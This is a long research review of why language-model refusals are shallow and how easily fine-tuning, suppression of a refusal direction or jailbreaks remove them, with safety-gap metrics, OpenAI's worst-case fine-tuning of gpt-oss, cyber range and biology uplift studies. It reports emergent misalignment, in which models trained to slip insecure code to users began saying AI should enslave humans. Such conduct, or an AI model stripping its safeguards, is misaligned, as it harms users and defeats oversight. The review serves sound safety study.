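The best-known explanation, from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, is that safety fine-tuning mostly changes how a model begins its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like that, the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal.

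This is true even of a model that has had no safety fine-tuning, because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. Making it start with an apology of this sort reduced the figure to 2.1%. So a developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words.

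To find out whether developers' training had in fact done this, they measured how far the aligned model (the one with safety fine-tuning) differs from its base model at each position in a harmful answer. They took a harmful request, x, and a harmful answer to it, y, and went through the answer one token at a time. At each position k, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token, v. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

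D_k = Σ_v P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. If the two models assign the same probabilities, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as the aligned model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

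As an invented example, suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives a 95% probability to starting a refusal and the base model gives it 10%. If we treat all other outcomes as a single alternative and use natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.0. If, twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model gives a 2% probability to breaking off and the base model gives it 1%, the divergence at that position is only about 0.004.

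For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People don't write example answers that start to explain a crime and then stop to apologise. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never gets to the middle of a harmful answer, so it rarely receives a low score for what it would have written there.

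The chance that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the chance that it starts that answer times the chance that it finishes it once started. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks very safe. If only the first number rises to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.81.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the compliance rate very quickly. Training makes the biggest corrections at tokens the model gave a low probability. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. For an aligned model, the least probable part of a harmful example is the opening of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect. The 2024 study tracked Llama 2 7B as it trained on 100 harmful examples. Its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates,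 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The researchers then tested this explanation by repeating the training with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak penalty for later ones. Llama 2's compliance rate rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, and Gemma's to 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. The models could still learn harmless tasks, though Llama 2 improved somewhat less at mathematics. This is good evidence that much of the effect comes from changes to the opening tokens. The penalty protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose it on customers, but someone with a copy of the weights would leave it out. *RefusalGuard* has the same limitation.

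A developer could instead try, before release, to train the model to refuse even after the opening tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.8% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. Much of the gain comes well after the opening tokens.

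Deeper refusals help most against tricks that get a model past its opening words, and less against further training. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained Llama 2's refusals less than the original's, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them. Developers who train models to resist tampering face the same problem. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them harder.

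The explanation may also fit current models less well. The models in the 2024 study answered immediately and refused in stock phrases. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some give a partial answer where an older model would have refused outright. In these models, the first few words of the reply may not determine whether the model refuses.

### A single direction inside the model

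A second line of research studies a model's internal activity when it refuses. At any moment, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers call a pattern in that list a direction, and it can be strong, weak or absent.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal largely depends on a single direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Suppressing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Since refusal seems to depend largely on one mechanism rather than many, it is less surprising that fine-tuning on a few examples can remove it.

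*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled a model's statements that it lacks some ability. But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including needless ones. The paper concludes that the different kinds share a common core. According to the review of research in *Minionese* (2026), a group led by Wollschläger found in 2025 that each of a family of directions can control refusal. The earlier claim of a "single" direction was therefore probably too strong. The practical point still holds, because a family of related directions is still a small part of what goes on in a model.

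Fine-tuning appears to weaken the model's refusal mechanism without destroying it. Asif and Amiri followed Llama 3.1 8B through ordinary fine-tuning and measured how strongly harmful prompts activated its refusal-related directions. The strength fell to 68% of its original value as the compliance rate rose from 7% to 41%. The directions also shifted. Chhabra and colleagues took the refusal direction of the original Llama 2 and strengthened it in the medical version, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 31% to 4%. If fine-tuning had erased the mechanism, strengthening the original direction should have had little effect.

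### Complying is different from volunteering harm

Recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it also seem to be separate processes inside a model. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for each in a model's internal activity. Under some jailbreaks, that activity still marked the request as harmful even though the model answered it. A model can therefore lose its refusals and otherwise stay much as it was, answering ordinary requests as before.

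Other kinds of training make a model give harmful answers that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, and on a selected set of these they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

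They also compared this model with one that other training had made compliant. The compliant model accepted far more harmful requests but seldom gave misaligned answers to innocent questions, while the model trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests. When the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant deceiving its user or doing what its user wants.

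Later experiments showed that emergent misalignment does not depend on training with code or on the loss of refusals. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The smallest of these models had half a billion weights, and misalignment rates reached up to 40%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that it also appears in models that never had safety training. The paper traced it largely to internal features associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse it.

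The two conditions can overlap. Yang and colleagues found that reversal made one Llama 2 model's output about 30 times as toxic on a test of hateful language, so training on harmful examples can change a model's tone as well as how readily it complies. The distinction still matters for judging risk. A person planning a fraud would want the compliant model because it follows instructions. A model that produces harmful output unprompted is a danger to anyone who uses it, including the fraudster, who couldn't rely on its advice.

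### What a compliance rate leaves out

Refusals can be hard to count. A simple method is to search each response for stock refusal phrases, but Arditi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether a response without such a phrase is harmful, or even coherent. A response that contains one isn't always a refusal, either. Yang and colleagues saw responses that began by objecting that something was illegal and then explained it anyway, so they checked by hand the responses that their automatic filter had let through.

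Judging responses with another model can also produce inconsistent results. Asif and Amiri's protected version of Gemma 2 9B refused 98.7% of the prompts in one test set, yet 22.6% of its responses to those prompts got a top or near-top score for harmfulness. At least a fifth of the responses must therefore have counted both as refusals and as seriously harmful. Small differences between compliance rates from different papers mean little as a result, but this sort of disagreement can't explain a rise from 1% to 80%.

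A more basic problem is that hardly any of these scores depend on whether the answer is right. The 2023 study used GPT-4 to judge whether a response broke the usage policy, not whether its instructions would work. Yang and colleagues had people rate the responses of an altered Llama 2 model. The raters called 76% of them extremely harmful, but they were rating how the text read, and nobody tried anything out.

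How much this matters depends on the request. Lermen and colleagues print an article by their altered model that plays down the dangers of smoking and cites a study that doesn't exist. An invented study may still be effective in propaganda, but a technical task will fail if a step is invented, and may fail if the answer is too general to act on.

General ability scores show that the altered models still worked, but not that they worked well. After extra training, the smaller Llama 2 model in Yang and colleagues' study answered 98.5% of the harmful questions and solved about a quarter of a set of school mathematics problems.

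## Tests of what models can do once refusals are gone

Neither a compliance rate nor a knowledge test measures both how much a model knows and whether it will share that knowledge. In 2025 researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, combined the two measures in a single number and tracked how it changed when they removed a model's refusals.

### Compliance multiplied by accuracy

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define *effective dangerous capability* as a model's capacity to supply accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they settled for an estimate:

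effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

The accuracy figure comes from an existing test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but someone who can answer them probably knows things that would help with a weapon or an attack. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly harmful questions, and another AI model judged whether each response complied. To stop refusals from lowering the accuracy score, the researchers took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would otherwise have refused.

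Suppose a model gets 70% of the multiple-choice questions right and complies with 5% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If further training raises its compliance rate to 95% without teaching it anything, its effective dangerous capability rises 19-fold, to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The *safety gap* is the difference between the two values, here 0.63.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the comparison on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The table gives their biology results before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The values in the last three columns were calculated by multiplying the published figures, and the gaps were calculated before rounding the products.

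| Model | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
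| Qwen 0.5B | 51% / 45% | 74% / 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% / 67% | 75% / 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% / 75% | 43% / 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% / 82% | 20% / 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% / 84% | 21% / 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly changed in any model except the smallest Qwen, which fits the earlier evidence that safety fine-tuning hides knowledge without deleting it. The smallest and largest Llama models look almost equally harmless with their refusals in place, but once the refusals are removed, the largest scores twice as high as the smallest. A developer who tested only the released versions would miss that difference.

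Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. That is broadly right, but the trend isn't smooth. The 70B Llama has a smaller gap than the 8B one because it answered 18% of the harmful questions as released. The two smallest Qwen models have almost no gap, or a negative one, because they answered about three-quarters of the harmful questions as released. The unaltered Qwen 1.5B scores 0.50, nearly as high as the Llama 8B with its refusals removed. So a small safety gap can mean that a model has little harmful knowledge or that it never refused much.

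The pattern for chemistry and computer security was similar. On security questions, for instance, the largest Llama went from 0.03 to 0.54.

Harmless training material had a surprisingly large effect. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, many of which showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the harmful biology questions. Asif and Amiri found compliance rates less than half as high when they fine-tuned the same model on other harmless material, so the evidence on how much fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusals is still inconsistent.

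### Why the product is only a rough estimate

Multiplying the two rates treats them as independent. The quantity that matters is the share of harmful requests that a model both answers and answers correctly:

P(complies and is correct) = P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies)

The estimate uses the model's overall accuracy for the last term, but its accuracy on the questions it answers may be higher or lower, depending on which ones it refuses. With 70% accuracy and 50% compliance, the product is 35%, while the true share of questions answered correctly could be anywhere between 20% and 50%.

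If accuracy on the harmful questions really were 70%, multiplying it by the compliance rate would give a close estimate of the share answered correctly in the most interesting cases, where compliance is very low or very high. With 5% compliance, that share must be between 0% and 5%, and with 95% compliance, it must be between 65% and 70%.

The bigger doubt is about the accuracy figure. Recognising the right option among four is easier than writing correct instructions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Guessing also inflates the estimate. A model that knew nothing and never refused would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, which would give it an "effective dangerous capability" of 0.25. A standard correction for guessing subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides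 the result by 0.75. This lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 57% to 43% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%.

For a task with many steps, the product can also understate the difference between models. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model's chance of getting each step right equals its test accuracy. The smallest Llama would then complete the task correctly 0.4% of the time and the largest about 20% of the time. In real tasks, an error is less likely to ruin the result, since people notice mistakes and ask again, but a model that scores twice as high on the product may still be far more than twice as useful.

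### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers of open-weight models had usually tested only the released version.

The tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training on one. The attackers in the 2023 experiments were much weaker, and removing refusals there cost a few hundred dollars at most.

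An attacker might remove a model's refusals and might also add skill by training it further on the dangerous subject, which is where most of the money goes. OpenAI removed refusals by rewarding a model for complying with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test. Someone could add skill without meaning any harm, since much of the same training would also make a model better at ordinary biology or at defending computers.

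#### Biology

For biology, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained it to browse the web better, and gave it specialised material. OpenAI then tested the model on four sets of questions. One required long-form answers about biological threats, and the others covered errors in laboratory protocols, tacit knowledge, and troubleshooting procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online.

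The largest change was on the long-form questions. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer them, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of only about 20%. The altered version stayed below the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had added training material for that task.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals wouldn't lower its scores. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests.

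The researchers also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but not by much:

- On tacit knowledge it was comparable to Kimi K2.
- On protocol errors it was slightly better than DeepSeek's model.
- On the long-form questions the differences from all three were within the noise.
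- On the unpublished procedures it was clearly better than all of them, and so was the unaltered gpt-oss.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 had any success without hints.

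The original gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber tests, perhaps because they look like ordinary security practice, so removing refusals couldn't improve its results. Web browsing didn't help much either. The altered model didn't use the browser in 74% of its attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That might be feasible for someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on another person's network.

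### Does "minimal marginal risk" hold up?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison can be criticized as uneven because OpenAI put substantial resources into making its own model dangerous but tested the three rivals without any malicious fine-tuning, using jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get around their refusals.

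This unevenness favours OpenAI's conclusion. Suppose the altered gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and an unaltered rival scores 57, so gpt-oss appears to add three points. An attacker who can fine-tune one model can fine-tune the other. If the same training would lift the rival to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing, and if it wouldn't help the rival at all, the difference stays at three points. The difference doesn't grow in either case, so a fairer test would probably have found a smaller marginal risk. It would also have found that the models already in circulation were more dangerous than anyone had measured, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge when they say they underestimated the rivals' worst case.

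A more serious gap is that the rival open models weren't tested on cybersecurity, where gpt-oss was compared only with o3. The claim that gpt-oss adds minimal risk beyond other open models is therefore based on the biology tests, and the reassurance about cyberattacks depends on gpt-oss having been bad at them.

OpenAI may also have underestimated what an attacker could get gpt-oss to do. Its training sets were small and its tools fairly basic, and Wallace and colleagues note that better arrangements of tools and sub-agents had improved results elsewhere. They also say an attacker might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error several points wide.

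The conclusion also depends on its date. It compares one model with its competitors in mid-2025, and that baseline was changing even during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio could compare gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model. Whatever gpt-oss added soon became common. Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases could add up, and thought that even small open-weight models might cross the "High" threshold if progress continued.

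As a judgment on one release, the conclusion seems sound. It gives little reason for confidence about later models.

### Whether removing refusals damages the model

If removing refusals made models much less capable, that loss would offset some of the danger. The 2023 experiments found little change on general tests, and the results of the two 2025 studies are mostly consistent with this, with one complication.

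Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. The fine-tuned Llama 8B's score fell from 93% to 70%, although its multiple-choice accuracy hadn't changed, so it still had the knowledge but expressed it less well. The biggest model's score fell less, from 97% to 92%, and with only 100 questions, that drop could easily be chance.

In one study, suppressing the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that Arditi and colleagues identified, left the quality of answers almost unchanged. OpenAI's reward-based training also left performance almost unchanged, though OpenAI measured this with a science test rather than by rating the model's prose. When answers do get worse, the cause seems to be crude training on a few examples rather than the loss of refusals itself. Research in 2026 on jailbreaks, which don't change the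 model's weights, similarly found that stronger models lose less ability.

Removing refusals may therefore make a model somewhat worse, but developers can't count on it becoming much worse. The quality tests used harmless questions. A model might lose more ability on long technical problems than on trivia, but neither study tested this directly for harmful tasks.

### When the model does the work

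The biology tests are mostly about facts, which a person still has to act on. In cyberattacks and other digital tasks, the model can do the work itself, so whether the knowledge was already public matters much less.

When programmers repair a security flaw in an open-source program, the repair is often public before users receive the update. Anyone with enough skill can read it and work out what the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The model did this autonomously in a controlled test, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. All the information was public, but the skilled labour needed to exploit it used to be scarce.

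#### Kimi K3

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publicly released the model's weights after the tests, TechInformed reported.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. In one test, it had to develop attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target's machine.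 The strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other main test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best US models to between steps 28 and 29. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the attack without help.

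One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. Even a 10% rate could be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company is hit, because trying ten similar networks would give a 65% chance of getting through at least one. Real companies may be harder to attack than the test network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had left open on purpose.

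The security company Irregular also tested the model, and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was substantially more reliable over long operations than earlier open-weight models. However, on the company's hardest set of problems, the model made progress but produced no verified solutions.

Kimi K3 attempted these attacks without having its refusals removed, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. On cyber tasks, these models resemble the small Qwen models in the biology tests, where the safety gap is also narrow because the models refused so little to begin with.

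Closed models refuse more requests. OpenAI reports that Astra, a closed model in its GPT-6 series, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much more capable than Kimi K3, and its refusals and the monitoring around them restrict access to that ability.

#### The Astra models with their safeguards off

AISI measured that ability in December 2026 on a harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, and its security controls are stronger. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. All three are closed models.

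Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

The head start makes the result less impressive, but it can't easily explain why two models always succeeded and their predecessor always failed. Such models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

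In 2025, an expensive attempt to train the open-weight model gpt-oss to hack gained almost nothing, because the model kept failing at general skills such as patience and planning. Developers improve those skills for ordinary customers, so a model can become much better at hacking without anyone training it to hack. An attacker who waits for the next release may therefore gain more than one who spends a million dollars on the current model.

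### Comparing attackers with and without AI

A high score on a cyber range doesn't translate directly into damage. A simple risk model shows what else is needed. The earlier formula for added harm counted attempts as a single number, but for cyberattacks it helps to split them into the number of attackers, N, and the attempts each one makes in a year, a. With p as the chance that an attempt succeeds and h as the damage from one success, the expected damage per year is:

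D = N × a × p × h

The table compares two scenarios, and all its numbers are invented. In the second, AI draws in less skilled people, who make many more attempts on smaller targets.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5 | 20% | $1 million | $100 million |
| With AI | 300 | 20 | 10% | $500,000 | $300 million |

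With AI, each attempt is half as likely to succeed and each success does half as much damage, but total damage triples because the number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 600. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made attackers less effective.

The result depends heavily on how many attempts AI makes affordable. If attackers in the second world still made only five attempts each, the expected damage would be $75 million, less than without AI, so the price of an attempt matters as well as the success rate. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with the closed models.

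Defenders who use similar models can also lower p. Cyber evaluations mostly measure what a model can do against a network with no active defenders. They give some idea of p, and the cost figures give some idea of a, but N and h have to be estimated from evidence about real attackers.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The capabilities of closed models may soon be available without any refusals. How soon depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

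In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considered the range results weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

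In October, Epoch AI got a similar figure with a different method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines several cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the lag can be shorter on general ability.

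| Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

These figures measure different things, so the difference between 93 days and seven months may partly reflect the choice of tests and models. Moonshot also says it deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

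Kimi K3.1 Pro kept a lot of capability, whatever Moonshot removed from it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than earlier ones. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held, while open models had become more capable.

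For cyberattacks, the refusals of closed models therefore seem to give defenders several months with the strongest models before attackers get something similar without restrictions. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the most recent jumps, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model that came after some of them. If the lag stays at four to seven months, then sometime in the first half of 2027 an open-weight model could match what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Its size may limit who can run it, since Moonshot's current model already has around three trillion weights, about 25 times as many as the larger gpt-oss.

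## Trials on written tasks against people with internet access only

An uplift study measures how much a model helps the person using it, which tests of the model alone don't measure. Most of these studies have asked for written answers because laboratory work is slow and expensive. The best-known early attempt used a model with its refusals removed, but it had no comparison group with internet access only.

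### A hackathon without a comparison group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people tried to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The organisers chose a virus they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants ranged from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they had one to three hours.

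Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B side by side. One was Meta's ordinary chat model. The other was a version whose refusals another developer had removed for about $200, and which the researchers had trained further on published virology papers. Participants could also search the web for material the models mentioned.

The organisers told participants to state their pretended malicious purpose openly. A real attacker would lie, but Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model that reliably refuses every dangerous request. Users could get around Llama 2's refusals, but it nearly always refused when the purpose was obvious. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

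The altered model nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark that the request was unethical. The researchers checked the chat logs against their list of the key information for several routes to the virus. No participant collected everything needed for any one route, though one came very close. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful than the ordinary one. Its answers also contained false facts and made-up references, which wasted a lot of participants' time. Members of the research team, who could recognise the errors, obtained a complete route from it in under an hour.

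Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release. The hackathon is decent evidence about the effect of refusals, because it compared a model with refusals to a similar one without them. But the conclusion is about what a release adds to what people can already find online, and, as Kapoor and colleagues complained, the study made no comparison with people who had only the internet.

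*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 blog post, made this objection at length. It argued that open models add to biological risk only if they supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and if the lack of that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. The researchers had compiled their checklist from public sources, so experts could clearly find the information online, but how much a beginner could find remained unknown.

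The blogger also noticed a change between two versions of the paper. Critics of the original had objected to the extra training on virology papers, since those papers were public too. The revised version stated that this training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment to support this.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that models make it quicker to understand a subject and judge whether an idea is feasible, even if the information can be found elsewhere, and that ease affects what people do. The blogger parodied this passage by rewriting it as a warning about Google search, with printed journals in place of the internet. The parody was just as plausible, and few people would ban search engines because of it.

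One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, agreeing that a group limited to Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous and that the study didn't show that existing open models increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a capable model acts as a cheap expert who can explain concepts and troubleshoot experiments. The author suggested that anyone sure such a model won't help with weapons should also be willing to bet that it will do almost nothing for drug research.

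A critic replied that most questions to a tutor are innocent. Someone who wants to check whether an experiment has worked doesn't need to mention a weapon, and a closed model with its refusals intact will help them. If innocent questions cover most of what a beginner needs, removing refusals adds little.

In *Public Weights?*, the blogger jefftk (2023), who worked with some of the researchers, liked many things about the paper but thought its intended message was unclear. That seems right. The argument about tutors may well be correct, but the hackathon did little to test it.

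### What a control group adds

In an uplift study, the people without the model are the control group. Suppose beginners with a model find 12 of the 20 items on a checklist. If similar beginners find 11 with a search engine, the model has added one item, but if they find three, it has added nine.

Researchers should decide at random who gets the model, because keener or more skilled people might otherwise choose it more often. The estimated uplift is then the difference between the two average scores. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate, is:

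SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, or how widely they vary, and n is the number of people or teams. 1 means with the model and 0 without it. The true uplift probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, or a little more when the groups are tiny. Small groups and widely varying scores widen that range.

Even a large written trial can show only whether people with a model write better answers than people who search, which bears on the blogger's condition about information that is hard to get elsewhere. It can't show whether missing information was the main obstacle, because graders compare a plan with what experts believe would work. A laboratory trial is needed to find out whether the plan's writer could get the materials, carry out the steps or notice that something had gone wrong.

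### The controlled studies of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a controlled study for RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had language model A, and a third had the internet and language model B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

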